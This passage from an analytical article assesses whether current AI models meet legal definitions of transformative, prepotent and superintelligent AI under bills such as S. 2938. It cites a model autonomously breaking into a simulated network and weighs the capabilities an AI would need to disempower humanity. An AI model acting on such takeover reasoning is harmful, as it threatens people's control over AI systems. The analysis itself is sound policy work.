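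| Transformative AI: causes a change like the industrial revolution | Not so far | Furman calls signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large" | Whether such a change is already unavoidable |
| Prepotent AI: transforms the Earth and nobody can stop it | Almost certainly not | People still run the models in data centres that they can switch off | What large groups of such models could do together |
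| S. 2938: autonomous, human-level and able to modify itself | Disputed | GPT-6.2 Astra can work alone for hours, but on a fixed goal | Which people, which tasks, and what "potentially" covers |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: exceeds people in most domains, or could disempower humanity | Probably not | Results are excellent in mathematics and cybersecurity but uneven elsewhere | Which list of domains to use, and whether the power part has been met |
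| Executive Order 14434: makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | Yes | Both models do this whenever anyone uses them | Nothing, until the legal definition changes |

The verdict on DeepMind's bar is the least likely of the negative ones to be wrong. The models clearly fail at inventing training methods, which is a large part of AI research, and no one has shown them beating whole communities of experts in most other fields. The first failure alone wouldn't disprove superiority at *virtually* all tasks. The verdict on transformative AI may need revising if historians eventually date a new industrial revolution to 2026, because these models could turn out to have helped cause it.

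S. 2938 is the hardest to apply. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network without help, which looks like autonomy, but the network was a closed simulation and the goal was fixed, while the bill refers to open-ended environments and broad objectives. An examiner could count the tools the model built along the way among its "functions", or could decide that only changes to the model itself qualify.

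The requirement to match people is no clearer. If Genewein and colleagues are right that current models fall short of AGI, those models fail this requirement and aren't superintelligent under S. 2938. Another examiner who chose mostly written exams as the tasks could reach the opposite result. Both examiners could agree on every score, so more testing would not settle the matter until Congress or a regulator chose the tasks and the people to compare the models with.

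The same choice would settle most of the ability part of the Sanders–Casar bill, and might reverse the verdict in the table if "match" were restored to the text. It would not help settle the power part. GPT-6.2 Astra's success against Zero Energy is strong evidence of one skill that a system might need to disempower humanity, but it is not evidence that the model could raise money, recruit allies, or keep control of anything once people noticed and began to fight back.
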